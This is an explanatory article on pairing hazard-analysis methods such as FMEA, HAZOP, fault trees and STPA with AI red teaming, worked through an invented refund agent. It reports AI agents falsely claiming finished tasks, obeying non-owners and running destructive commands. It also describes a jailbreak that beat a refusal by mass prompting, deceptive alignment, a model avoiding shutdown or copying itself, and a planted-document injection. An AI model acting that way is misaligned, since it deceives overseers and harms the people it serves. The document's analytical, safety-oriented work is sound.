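# Combining hazard analysis with red teaming in AI safety assessment

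## What are hazard analysis and red teaming?

Hazard analysis and red teaming are two ways of finding out how a system could cause harm before it does so. In a hazard analysis, people follow a fixed, documented procedure to identify hazards and their causes from a description of the system, such as a design drawing or a map of who controls what. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the system itself fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses. Engineers have analysed the hazards of aircraft and chemical plants since the mid-twentieth century. Red teaming grew out of military exercises and reached AI through computer security.

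AI developers have taken up red teaming far more widely than hazard analysis. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, says that many AI companies already use red teaming. For System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard-analysis technique that looks for ways control over a system can become inadequate, the report points to uses in the research literature.

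### Losses, hazards and risks

A loss is an outcome, such as deaths or stolen money, that the people responsible for a system or the people it affects find unacceptable. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) quotes that definition and gives high voltage and disease-causing agents as examples. Analysts who use STPA define a hazard more narrowly, as a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions.

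Suppose a rubber seal in an airliner's brakes wears out. Fluid leaks past it, pressure in the brake hose drops, and the left wheel doesn't brake on landing. The aircraft slows too little and drifts to one side. The potential loss is a fatal collision. Under ISO's broad definition, almost anything in this chain could count as a hazard, including the worn seal. In STPA, the hazard is the aircraft's state on the runway, moving too fast and off its line, and the worn seal is one of several possible causes. That state may harm nobody on a long, empty runway but kills people if another aircraft is in the way, which is why STPA's definition includes the worst case.

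Risk is harder to define because ISO has more than one definition. Its general vocabulary, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", with a note that the effect can be good as well as bad. For AI, Ziosi and colleagues prefer the definition in a separate ISO guide on safety, which ties risk to the probability and severity of harm. In the brake example, probability is how often a landing aircraft loses its braking in this way, and severity is how many people die when it does.

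Risk identification is the process of "finding, recognising and describing risks". It covers the sources of a risk, the events that could follow, their causes and their possible consequences. Ziosi and colleagues place it second among the five steps of risk management:

1. In planning, an organisation settles what system it is examining, in what setting, and how much risk it will accept.
2. In identification, it draws up the list of risks.
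3. In analysis, it works out how likely and how severe each one is.
4. In evaluation, it compares the results with the limits it set during planning.
5. In mitigation, it reduces the risks that exceed those limits.

Every later step depends on the list of risks produced in the second step. If a risk is missing from that list, nobody estimates its probability, and any safeguard against it is there only by luck. Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has taken its planned measures, and the ISO vocabulary notes that it "can contain unidentified risk".

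Despite its name, hazard analysis belongs mostly to risk identification and only partly to what ISO calls risk analysis. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two is loose, since many of the techniques also yield information about likelihood and safeguards. Experts disagree more openly about where red teaming belongs. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) puts one kind of red teaming under identification, as the means of discovering risks that nobody foresaw. Bengio and colleagues list both red teaming and STPA under analysis and evaluation. Some of this disagreement is only about labels, but a company that thinks of red teaming as a way to measure known risks will probably give its testers the list of risks it already has, and the testers will then have little reason to add to it.

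### Where the two practices came from

Engineers developed hazard analysis to identify possible accidents in advance, rather than only changing designs after accidents happened. In 1949 the US military documented a procedure for examining equipment part by part, recording each way a part could fail and how that failure would affect the rest of the equipment. This became failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). By the early 1960s NASA's contractors were using versions of it, including for the Apollo programme, and civil aviation had its own published guidance by 1967.

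The chemical industry developed a different procedure, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). It grew out of a review in 1963, when three people at Imperial Chemical Industries, then a major British manufacturer, met three days a week for four months to go through the plans for a phenol plant. They first asked what alternatives the designers had, and later asked how the process could deviate from what the designers intended. Interest in HAZOP surged after the 1974 Flixborough disaster, an explosion at an English chemical works, and within a decade British universities expected chemical engineering students to learn it.

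*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming, or at least the colour in its name, to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. Over time, red teams also began to argue against their own side. In 1973, Israeli analysts agreed unanimously that Arab troop movements posed no threat. After the war that followed, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to challenge prevailing assumptions. The Pentagon created formal red teams for much the same reason after the attacks of September 2001.

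Computer security adopted the name in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began having independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems. The US standards institute NIST still defines a red team as a group authorised to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems, according to WTOP (2026). The term spread to AI later. Few AI researchers without a military or security background knew it when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. A 2023 US executive order officially defined AI red teaming as organised testing, often done with the developers, to find an AI system's flaws and weak points.

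Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and has since lost some of that character. In their account, a red team in the older sense would question a project before anyone built it, asking whether it needs AI at all, whom it could hurt, and how its design might fail. Most AI red teams instead attack a finished model. The older kind of red teaming overlaps a good deal with hazard analysis, though it has no fixed procedure. The narrower kind, now usual in AI, differs more sharply from hazard analysis.

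### Four kinds of red teaming

Red-teaming exercises differ in the instructions testers get and in whom the testers work for. In targeted red teaming, testers look for risks named in advance. In open-ended red teaming, they look for risks that nobody has named; Campos and colleagues describe it as testing that does not "restrict exploration to predefined risk categories". Either kind can be in-house, with the developer's staff as testers, or third-party, with testers from outside the developer.

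OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used both kinds of instruction. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) write in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that when the aim is to understand new risks, outside testers often get open-ended instructions and can test the model as they choose. More structured exercises may come with set subject areas and threat models, which are worked-out assumptions about who might do harm and how.

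A developer's safety framework leads naturally to targeted, in-house testing. The framework is a published policy in which the company explains how it identifies, assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a scenario from Meta's framework in which an AI system carries out an entire break-in of a well-defended corporate network without human help. If Meta's employees try to make a new model do this, they are doing targeted, in-house red teaming, because they are testing for a specific outcome.

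The red team at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, does targeted testing from the outside, trying to get models to give particular answers they should never give. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test in which the team asked a system for instructions for making a lethal mixture at home. The system refused, so the testers ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of questions and prompts until it supplied a list of materials and a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

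The closest thing to open-ended in-house testing in OpenAI's account is a first look at a new model by the company's staff. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that an internal red team can start before the outside testers, collect early observations and advise on where to focus. The balance between open-ended and targeted testing changes during such a campaign, because staff usually choose the first areas to test, since they know the model best, and outside experts then narrow or widen the choice based on what they find.

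*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports open-ended testing by people outside the companies that develop the models. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can take actions as well as write text. The agents ran in a live laboratory environment with email accounts, lasting memory, access to files and the ability to run commands on a computer. Some of the researchers' requests were hostile and some were harmless. The researchers wrote up eleven cases, including agents that obeyed people who weren't their owners and agents that ran destructive commands. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the computer's state showed that it hadn't.

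### Reasoning from a description, watching the real thing

Analysts who work from a description of a system can examine it before it is built and consider events that would be too dangerous to stage. The group at Imperial Chemical Industries studied a phenol plant on paper. Campos and colleagues see the same advantage for AI, because developers can model risks before a new model is final, whereas open-ended red teaming needs a model to test.

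Analysis also leaves a traceable record. Organisations commonly list the risks they identify in a risk register, and Ziosi and colleagues want the register to include the scope, assumptions and method of the work, along with every later change. A sceptical reader can then find where the analysts considered the left brake, check what they assumed about it, and disagree. If the analysts never considered it, the reader can see that too. A red team can also keep careful notes, but these cover what its members tried, with no built-in list of what they should have tried.

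A hazard analysis will miss any hazard that depends on something its description of the system leaves out, however carefully the analysts follow the procedure. Campos and colleagues give an example from biology. Suppose a developer assesses whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and assumes that the danger lies in what the model learned during training. If models later become able to take in very long documents, a user can supply the specialist literature along with the question, and the model can help with knowledge it didn't learn in training. The original analysis may have been sound given its assumptions, but its description of the model didn't include this route.

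Red teamers watch what the system does, so they don't depend on the description in this way. Testers red teaming the speech feature of OpenAI's GPT-4o found that it sometimes answered in an unintended imitation of the user's voice. Ahmad and colleagues count this as the discovery of a new risk, and it's hard to see how an analyst would have predicted it from a specification saying that the model listens and then speaks. The false reports of finished work in *Agents of Chaos* are similar. A diagram of such an agent would probably show a "done" message after the work, and an analyst would have to think to question whether it was true.

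But testers see problems only where they look. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for red teaming by the public, describes the main aim of red teaming as a full view of a system's "harm surface". This principle is known as coverage, meaning here the share of a system's real hazards that an assessment has found. Nobody knows how many hazards there are. Twelve findings would be an excellent result if the system had fifteen hazards and a poor one if it had two hundred, and the testers can't tell which from the findings alone. Analysts have the same problem with their register, so both groups have to estimate coverage.

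The case for combining the two methods is that they fail differently. If analysts miss what the description omits, and red teamers miss what they don't think to try, each group should catch some of what the other overlooks, and using both should find more hazards than spending the same effort on one. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because the people who write the description may also brief the red teamers. If they overlook the same thing both times, both methods will miss the same hazards.

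### The refund agent

We can try out both methods on a small invented system, an AI agent that handles refund requests for an online shop. The agent reads customers' messages and looks up their orders. It can issue refunds of up to $200 by itself, but a human has to approve anything larger.

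## Which hazard-analysis techniques have been adapted for AI?

Hazard-analysis techniques differ mainly in where the analysts start. They may start with the parts of a system and ask how each could fail, start with an accident and ask what could cause it, or start with a list of risks that others have already found. Researchers have tried many of the well-known techniques on AI, often in short worked examples. Some of the fuller studies come from medicine, where an AI system does one job within a longer procedure.

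### Failure modes and their scores

An FMEA starts with what the system is supposed to do. In the usual procedure, which *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out, analysts break down the system's functions and list the ways each part or step could fail, called failure modes. They look for each failure mode's causes and trace its effects, first nearby and then across the whole system. They then score it for severity, occurrence (how likely it is) and detection (how hard it is to notice). Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number, which helps the team decide what to fix first.

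Suppose the online shop's staff do this for the refund agent, with scores from 1 to 10. One failure mode is that the agent refunds an item the customer never sent back. The staff give it 7 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 6 for detection, so its risk priority number is 7 × 5 × 6 = 210. Another is that the agent refunds a whole list of orders when it should refund one. That would be worse, but it's rarer and the day's totals would probably reveal it, so it gets 9 × 2 × 3 = 54. By these invented numbers, the shop should deal with the unreturned items first.

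That could easily be the wrong decision, because the scores are ranks, which show the order of the failures but not how far apart they are. Suppose refunding an unreturned item costs $200, happens once in 1,000 requests and goes unnoticed 40% of the time. Over a million requests, the shop would have 400 unnoticed failures and lose $80,000. Refunding a whole list might cost $50,000, happen once in 20,000 requests and go unnoticed 10% of the time. The shop would then have only five unnoticed failures but lose $250,000, about three times as much, from a failure with about a quarter of the score.

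FMEA practitioners know about this problem. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which covers radiotherapy, describes its scores as "expert-assigned ordinal quantities" rather than measured risks.

Equal scores can also hide different problems. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* applies FMEA to a clinical workflow in which doctors use an AI system's output. A model that isn't robust scores 240, largely because its mistakes are hard to notice, while a hardware failure scores 5. Later in the workflow, a doctor's own error and faulty output from the AI system both score 120 as causes of misinterpretation. The faulty output scores higher for occurrence, but the doctor's error is harder to detect, so they probably need different remedies.

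Several groups have run FMEA studies of automated radiotherapy planning, in which software outlines the areas to treat and plans how to deliver the radiation. According to *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, one team scored the same planning tool with the usual manual checks and then with automated checks built in. The automated checks lowered both the highest and the average risk score. Another group used its results to change the software's interface, checks and user training. These scores reflect how frequent, severe and hard to spot the experts expected failures to be, and don't measure actual harm to patients. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* calls FMEA "by nature subjective" because it reflects the team's experience and bias. The paper recommends continuous monitoring once clinics start using the software.

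These studies have probably been most useful for what they showed about people. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* reports that user error remained a major failure mode in several of them, even with most of the planning automated. An analysis of the software alone would have missed this. The work takes a lot of expert time. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) had specialists ask four language models for failure modes in one planning tool, to see whether the models could add any that the experts had missed.

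FMEA is harder to apply to a language model because it isn't obvious what the parts are. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) treat the training meant to make a model behave well as a component. The failure mode they analyze is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals, caused by training that rewards answers that trick human reviewers. They rate its severity as catastrophic, its chance of detection as extremely low and its occurrence as "low but non-zero". This describes the worry clearly enough, but a team would have very little evidence for turning "low" into a number.

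*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) uses the idea of failure modes to study real incidents but doesn't carry out a full FMEA, partly because outsiders can't identify a system's components from public data.

### Guide words and what-ifs

*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) describes the HAZOP procedure, in which a team combines the parameters of each part of a system, such as temperature or flow, with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". Each combination suggests a possible deviation from the design, and the team looks for its causes and effects. The guide words make people consider possibilities they might otherwise dismiss as silly.

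The refund agent's most important step is "issue refund". Four guide words give these results:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The agent tells the customer that it has paid, but no money moves | The payment system rejects the request and the agent ignores the error | The customer goes unpaid while the shop's records show a closed case |
| More | The agent pays twice for one $150 order | The payment system responds slowly, so the agent tries again | The shop loses $150, and no human sees it because each payment is under $200 |
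| Late | The refund goes out two weeks late | The warehouse forgot to log the returned parcel | The customer's bank has already reversed the payment, so the shop pays twice |
| Reverse | The agent charges the customer | The agent picks the wrong payment command | The customer pays twice and may complain to the bank |

"More" exposes a gap in the agent's description. The $200 limit applies to each refund, but nobody has decided whether it also applies to the total refunded for an order. "No" leads to the same kind of false report as in *Agents of Chaos*. A HAZOP could have raised that possibility in advance, though that's easier to say in hindsight.

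AI versions of HAZOP go back at least to 2015. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) cites one from that year for checking the test data of computer-vision systems. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adds new guide words and analyses a system at several levels, including the machine-learning life cycle and the inside of the model. When analysts apply one of its guide words, "attacked", to model deployment, they identify attacks that add a carefully calculated disturbance to the model's input, and backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that an attacker can trigger. A hazard at a lower level may have its cause at a higher one.

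The 2022 paper acknowledges that choosing guide words is "arguably a quite subjective activity". This seems a bigger problem for AI than for chemical plants. Chemical engineers have used "more" and "less" for decades and have a fair idea of what these words miss. A team that studies a language model with the same list might never ask what happens when a customer flatters the agent or keeps pressing it until it complies, because no guide word prompts the question.

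The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is a quicker relative of HAZOP. A facilitator leads a workshop through "what if?" questions, using a short set of prompts such as timing and amount. For the refund agent, someone might ask what happens if a customer forwards an email that seems to come from the shop's manager. SWIFT has been used in medicine. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a review of research on surgery, describes a study whose group sessions identified 102 risks outside the operation itself. By that study's own estimate, its top 20 recommendations covered about 75 per cent of the total risk. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared SWIFT with a healthcare version of FMEA in a clinic. SWIFT would be easy to try on an AI system, but its results depend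 heavily on who takes part.

### Working backward from a harm

A fishbone diagram puts an unwanted event at the head of a fish and broad categories of cause on the bones. Within each category, the analysts keep asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. Koessler and Schuett suggest using one before testing an AI agent, with the agent avoiding shutdown as the unwanted event. The categories could be the model's dangerous abilities, the researchers who run the test and the test procedure. The analysts would then ask whether the model could talk a researcher out of shutting it down, and whether the procedure leaves moments when nobody is watching, such as a change of shift.

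A fishbone diagram is quick to make and needs few resources, but if the analysts leave out a category, they'll probably miss its causes. Engineers often use ready-made categories such as machinery, people and management. For industrial AI projects, *TAI-PRM* groups the drivers of failure under headings that include physical equipment, social factors, data, interfaces and algorithms, and these would work as the diagram's categories. The diagram also can't show causes that feed back into each other, so Koessler and Schuett consider it unsuitable for problems such as competition between AI companies.

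A fault tree adds logic gates to this backward reasoning. The unwanted event is at the top, and the events that could produce it are below. All the events below an AND gate must happen for the event above it to occur, while any one event below an OR gate is enough.

Take a wrong refund as the top event for the refund agent. It can happen in two ways. A customer's message fools the agent and the limit check, a separate program that blocks suspicious payments, misses it. Or the order record is wrong, so the agent pays the wrong amount without anyone fooling it. Here are some invented probabilities for each request:

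- A message fools the agent: 0.02
- The limit check misses the resulting refund: 0.1
- The order record is wrong: 0.001

If all three events are independent, the AND gate multiplies the probabilities of a fooled agent and a missed refund: 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. For the OR gate, it's easiest to work out the chance that neither route leads to a wrong refund and subtract it from 1:

1 − (1 − 0.002) × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.003

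The shop should therefore expect about three wrong refunds in every 1,000 requests. The tree also shows the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event, which engineers call minimal cut sets. The two here are the fooled agent together with the missed refund, and the wrong order record by itself. Order records are rarely wrong, but they cause about a third of the wrong refunds because no other safeguard catches the error.

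The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption of independence. A fraudster who knows how to fool the agent may also know to ask for small sums that the limit check lets through. If the check misses half of these refunds instead of a tenth, the probability of a wrong refund nearly quadruples, to about 0.011. The 0.02 will also change over time. Touzet and colleagues point out that attackers learn, so their first 100 failed attempts shape the next one. Test results can replace some of the guesses, but only for attacks that testers have tried.

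Researchers have also drawn fault trees for much larger events, including a takeover by a superintelligent AI. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, doubt that such trees are enough, because an AI system can fail in ways that nobody put in the diagram. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, breakers and transformers and combine their failure rates, but they can't divide a neural network this way. The refund tree avoids this problem by treating the whole agent as one box with a probability of 0.02, so it doesn't show how a message fools the agent.

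### From causes to consequences

An event tree works forward from an initiating event through a series of yes-or-no questions. Touzet and colleagues start one with the release of a model that can write very convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or access. The questions that follow are whether somebody adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method and, if they don't, whether the attack reaches critical infrastructure. The answers may lead to anything from a minor disruption to a widespread power cut. Yes-or-no answers make the tree easy to follow, but they oversimplify, because defences often work only partly or only for some targets.

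A bow-tie diagram joins the two kinds of tree. It puts the unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Analysts then add controls that either prevent the event or limit the damage. In one of Koessler and Schuett's examples, a model copies itself during or just after training. The causes include access to extra hardware and help from a person the model has persuaded. Preventive controls include cutting the training computers off from other networks and requiring several people to approve access. One consequence is that the developer may not know whether it has found every copy, so it needs software that detects copies and a plan for responding.

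Their example includes physical access controls on both sides of the knot. Anyone who defeats those controls removes one barrier before the event and another after it, but the diagram makes them look like separate defences. Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that bow-ties ignore interactions between controls, and that drawing one often records what people already know. A record of existing controls is still useful to a red team, which can test whether each one works. It would also help an attacker, so Koessler and Schuett want companies to guard some of these diagrams closely.

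### Lists of risks and possible futures

Analysts can also start from a risk taxonomy, a structured list of known risks, and many of these exist for AI. MIT's AI Risk Repository collects more than 1,700 risks, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) designed the catalogue in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* as a checklist for general-purpose AI. It covers sources of risk from training data to cyberattacks, but they warn readers not to treat it as complete.

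Combining the categories of a taxonomy can help identify new risks. Koessler and Schuett use a scheme that classifies global catastrophes by the system they damage, how they spread and why people fail to stop them. The original scheme mentioned only one catastrophic risk from AI, its use in weapons. Koessler and Schuett combine food supply with automation bias (people's tendency to trust machines too much) to identify another risk, that food supply chains come to depend completely on AI and then break down.

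But a list of risks contains nothing about the particular system being analyzed. The shop's staff could read all 1,700 entries without learning that their agent may pay twice when the payment system is slow. Making a good list also takes a lot of work. Google DeepMind's taxonomy of risks from language models, for example, had 23 authors.

Scenario planning deals with the world around a system. A group chooses a few driving forces, combines them into possible futures and looks for the risks in each. Two forces that can each go two ways produce four scenarios. For an AI company, the forces might include new regulation and whether competitors release their models for anyone to download. The company can also plan for emergencies, such as the theft of a model. Koessler and Schuett note that there is little evidence that scenarios developed this way happen. This matters less for hazard analysis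 than for forecasting, because a scenario that never happens can still reveal a hazard.

### What Koessler and Schuett recommended in 2023

Koessler and Schuett wrote their review for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people on a wide range of mental tasks. They found more than 100 risk-assessment techniques in an international standard and in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They selected ten, looking for ones that could handle rare but catastrophic events, complex interactions and disagreement among experts.

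Their strongest recommendations went to three techniques:

- risk taxonomies
- the Delphi technique, in which experts make forecasts independently and revise them after reading each other's reasons
- risk matrices, which are grids that rank risks by likelihood and consequence

They also recommended scenario planning, fishbone and bow-tie diagrams, and causal mapping, in which a group draws how events influence each other. They were more cautious about STPA, which they thought promising but slow to learn and apply.

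Koessler and Schuett excluded FMEA, HAZOP, fault trees and event trees from their list as traditional hardware techniques that might be too simple for catastrophic risks from AI. They left out SWIFT because it was too similar to the fishbone. These choices are somewhat inconsistent, since the list includes the bow-tie, which consists of a fault tree and an event tree, and the fishbone, which they describe as a special kind of fault tree. They included these two for other reasons, including that the bow-tie addresses controls and that both are easy to draw. The list is therefore better evidence of which techniques seemed practical for AI companies in 2023 than of which find the most hazards.

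It also reflects the risks they had in mind, such as events that kill several million people. Their reasons for leaving out HAZOP are weaker for a refund agent. They said that companies should reconsider the hardware techniques if, for example, AI systems became part of critical infrastructure or one AI system had to keep another in check. They limited the review to general techniques from other industries, which excluded red teaming, so the review has no advice on combining red teaming with hazard analysis.

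The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* gives a different list of examples: STPA, red teaming, risk matrices, safety cases and probabilistic risk assessment. Safety cases are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Probabilistic risk assessment is a family of methods from the nuclear and space industries for estimating how likely and how severe accidents are. Bengio and colleagues say that some developers include basic risk matrices in their safety frameworks, and caution that not every method will suit every developer.

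### Starting from what a model can do

Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted probabilistic risk assessment to general-purpose AI. Their method, aspect-oriented hazard analysis, starts from a system's characteristics, whereas an FMEA would start from its parts. These characteristics fall into three groups. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge covers subjects such as computer security or biology. Affordances are the inputs, tools and surroundings that let the system act, such as the refund agent's access to the payment system. A fourth group, impact domains, covers the people, institutions and ecosystems that could be harmed.

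The taxonomy divides these groups into smaller ones until it reaches individual hazards. At the lowest levels it offers only examples, and assessors have to add hazards that fit their own system. They do this in three ways:

1. In bottleneck analysis, they take one aspect, imagine it at the highest level that is plausible for the system, hold everything else fixed and ask what harm becomes possible.
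2. In competence-incompetence analysis, they look for harm from things the system does well as well as from its mistakes. A system may be very good at planning and bad at noticing side effects, and carry out a dangerous plan competently.
3. In aspect interaction analysis, they combine aspects. Logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network could together allow attacks that none of them would allow alone.

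The assessors then trace each hazard to a harm, step by step. In one example, an AI system can add outside documents to its store of information. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. The system later retrieves it while answering an ordinary question, follows the instructions and sends private data to a stranger. Assessors can follow such a chain forward from the system's ability to take in documents, or backward from the leak. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there isn't enough data for precise figures.

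Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is reasonable when the main danger is a risk that nobody has listed. But covering every combination soon becomes impractical, since even 50 aspects make 1,225 pairs. For combinations of three or more, they suggest working from known and imagined threats rather than checking them all.

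The method also relies on knowing what the system can do, because assessors have to imagine its capabilities at their highest plausible level. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that tests can only put a lower bound on that level. The hazard analysis therefore depends partly on the same red teaming whose gaps it should help to fill. The researchers accept this, and want to use the analysis to guide testing and the test results to correct the analysis.

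### Does a general-purpose model have a boundary?

A common objection to using these techniques on AI is that they need a bounded system with a clear purpose. An FMEA team has to know what each part is for, and a HAZOP team needs an intended result before it can look for deviations. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* warns that HAZOP results become questionable when the study's boundary is too large or poorly defined. A general-purpose language model can write poems, plan holidays and debug software. Ziosi and colleagues point out that its capabilities also depend on the prompt and the surrounding tools and systems.

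People use a model in a particular deployment, which has a purpose and a boundary. The refund agent, for example, has one job, a short list of tools and a $200 limit, and a HAZOP of a single step was enough to find a problem with that limit. Similarly, the radiotherapy studies worked because everyone knew what a good treatment plan should do.

This is a good reply for the shop, but it helps the model's developer much less. The developer has to decide whether to release the model before knowing about the refund agent or most other uses people will find. Ziosi and colleagues say that developers also need to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

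Even the shop's boundary is less firm than it looks. A customer can ask the refund agent to write malicious software, and a HAZOP of "issue refund" won't reveal whether it would agree. The staff could add a step called "answer the customer" and look for deviations from that, but the possible deviations would be as varied as the model's abilities. Analysts may also be tempted to draw the boundary wherever it makes their work easy. Wisakanto and colleagues raise this concern about safety cases, whose writers may choose a narrower setting than the one in which people will use the system.

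The objection is strongest against FMEA and HAZOP. Fault trees and bow-ties need a clearly defined harm but not a clearly defined purpose. A developer can ask how someone might use its model to make a biological weapon without knowing what else people will do with it. Somebody still has to think of the harm, and taxonomies and aspect-oriented analysis can help.

A developer might start from harms and capabilities, while the shop starts from the steps of its refund process. The shop may assume that the developer has made the model hard to fool, while the developer assumes that any business using the model will add its own checks on payments. Finding this gap between their analyses requires analysing the shop, the developer and the controls between them as one system. STPA was designed for this kind of analysis.

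## How can a whole AI deployment be analysed, rather than the model alone?

An accident can happen even when every part of a system works as its designers intended. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car-rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Customers took these cars on ferries and switched off their engines. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the cars as designed, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to tow the cars off.

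The handbook's account of the Mars Polar Lander is similar. The spacecraft slowed its descent with engines, which its software had to shut off as soon as it landed. Sensors on the legs signalled the landing, but they also normally gave false signals when the legs unfolded in the air, and nobody had put this in the software's requirements. The software treated a false signal as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. An FMEA team could have listed a false signal as a failure mode of the sensors, but to see the danger it would also have had to know that the software was already running when the legs unfolded. The programmers had started it early for an unrelated reason, to spread out the processor's work.

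An AI may do exactly what its developers trained it to do and still lead to a hazard, as Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting, and agrees to move the meeting. The agent emails the user's colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment. Nobody attacked the agent, and reading the calendar, moving meetings and sending emails are all part of its job. A test of the model alone wouldn't show whether the email is harmful, because that depends on who receives it and what the user wants them to know.

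Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the theory behind STPA in the early 2000s to explain such accidents. The theory treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands and gets feedback about what happened. It uses the feedback to estimate the current situation and chooses its next command based on that estimate. Thomas (2024), who wrote the handbook with Leveson, explains the Mars accident this way. The lander's computer got a touchdown signal in mid-air, wrongly registered that the lander had touched down, and gave a command that would have been right on the ground.

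An AI system can be both a controller and something that others control. For example, the refund agent controls payments, and the shop's staff control the agent.

### Losses and hazards of the refund agent

An STPA has four steps. In the first, the analysts decide what they want to prevent. They ask what each group with a stake in the system values, and turn the answers into losses. For the refund agent, they might choose three:

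- L1: The shop loses money.
- L2: A customer goes without money that the shop owes.
- L3: A customer's private details reach somebody else.

They then look for hazards, the states of the whole system that would lead to these losses in the worst case. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming individual parts at this stage, because analysts who start with "the agent misreads a message" may overlook every other cause of the same problem. They also advise against the word "unsafe", which doesn't tell anybody what to prevent, and suggest combining hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. Three are enough here:

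- H1: The shop has paid a refund that it doesn't owe (L1).
- H2: A refund that the shop owes is overdue (L2).
- H3: A message to one customer contains another customer's details (L3).

The analysts restate each hazard as a constraint that the system must satisfy. For H1, the shop must not pay refunds that it doesn't owe. They can add a second constraint that if the shop does pay such a refund, somebody must notice in time to recover the money. Nobody at the shop has that job yet, so the analysts have already found a problem in the first step.

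### Who controls what

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. Suppose the limit check holds any refund above $200, and any smaller one that looks suspicious, until the human approver decides. The shop then has three controllers:

| Controller | Commands | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Human approver | Approve or reject a refund on hold | The agent's summary of the case |
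| Limit check | Hold a refund | The amount and the customer's account |
| Agent | Issue a refund, reply to the customer | The customer's messages, the order record and payment confirmations |

The diagram also includes the customer, who sends the agent messages and gets replies and money. The shop can't give customers commands, so it has to make the system safe whatever they write.

Once the analysts have drawn the structure, they can see that the approver, whose job is to check the agent's work, depends entirely on the agent for information. The earlier HAZOP of "issue refund" was unlikely to reveal this because it looked at one step that the agent carries out without the approver.

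### Commands that cause harm

The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. Falzone and Treynor (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, which the computing association USENIX published, list four types. A controller may fail to give a command that the system needs, give a wrong one, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it for too long. The analysts go through the types for every command in the diagram. For the limit check's "hold a refund", they might find these:

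| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The limit check doesn't hold two $190 refunds when the agent has split a false claim for $380 between them | H1 |
| Given wrongly | The limit check holds a $90 refund that the shop owes, when no approver is at work for a week | H2 |
| Wrong time | The limit check holds a refund after the money has left the shop's account | H1 |
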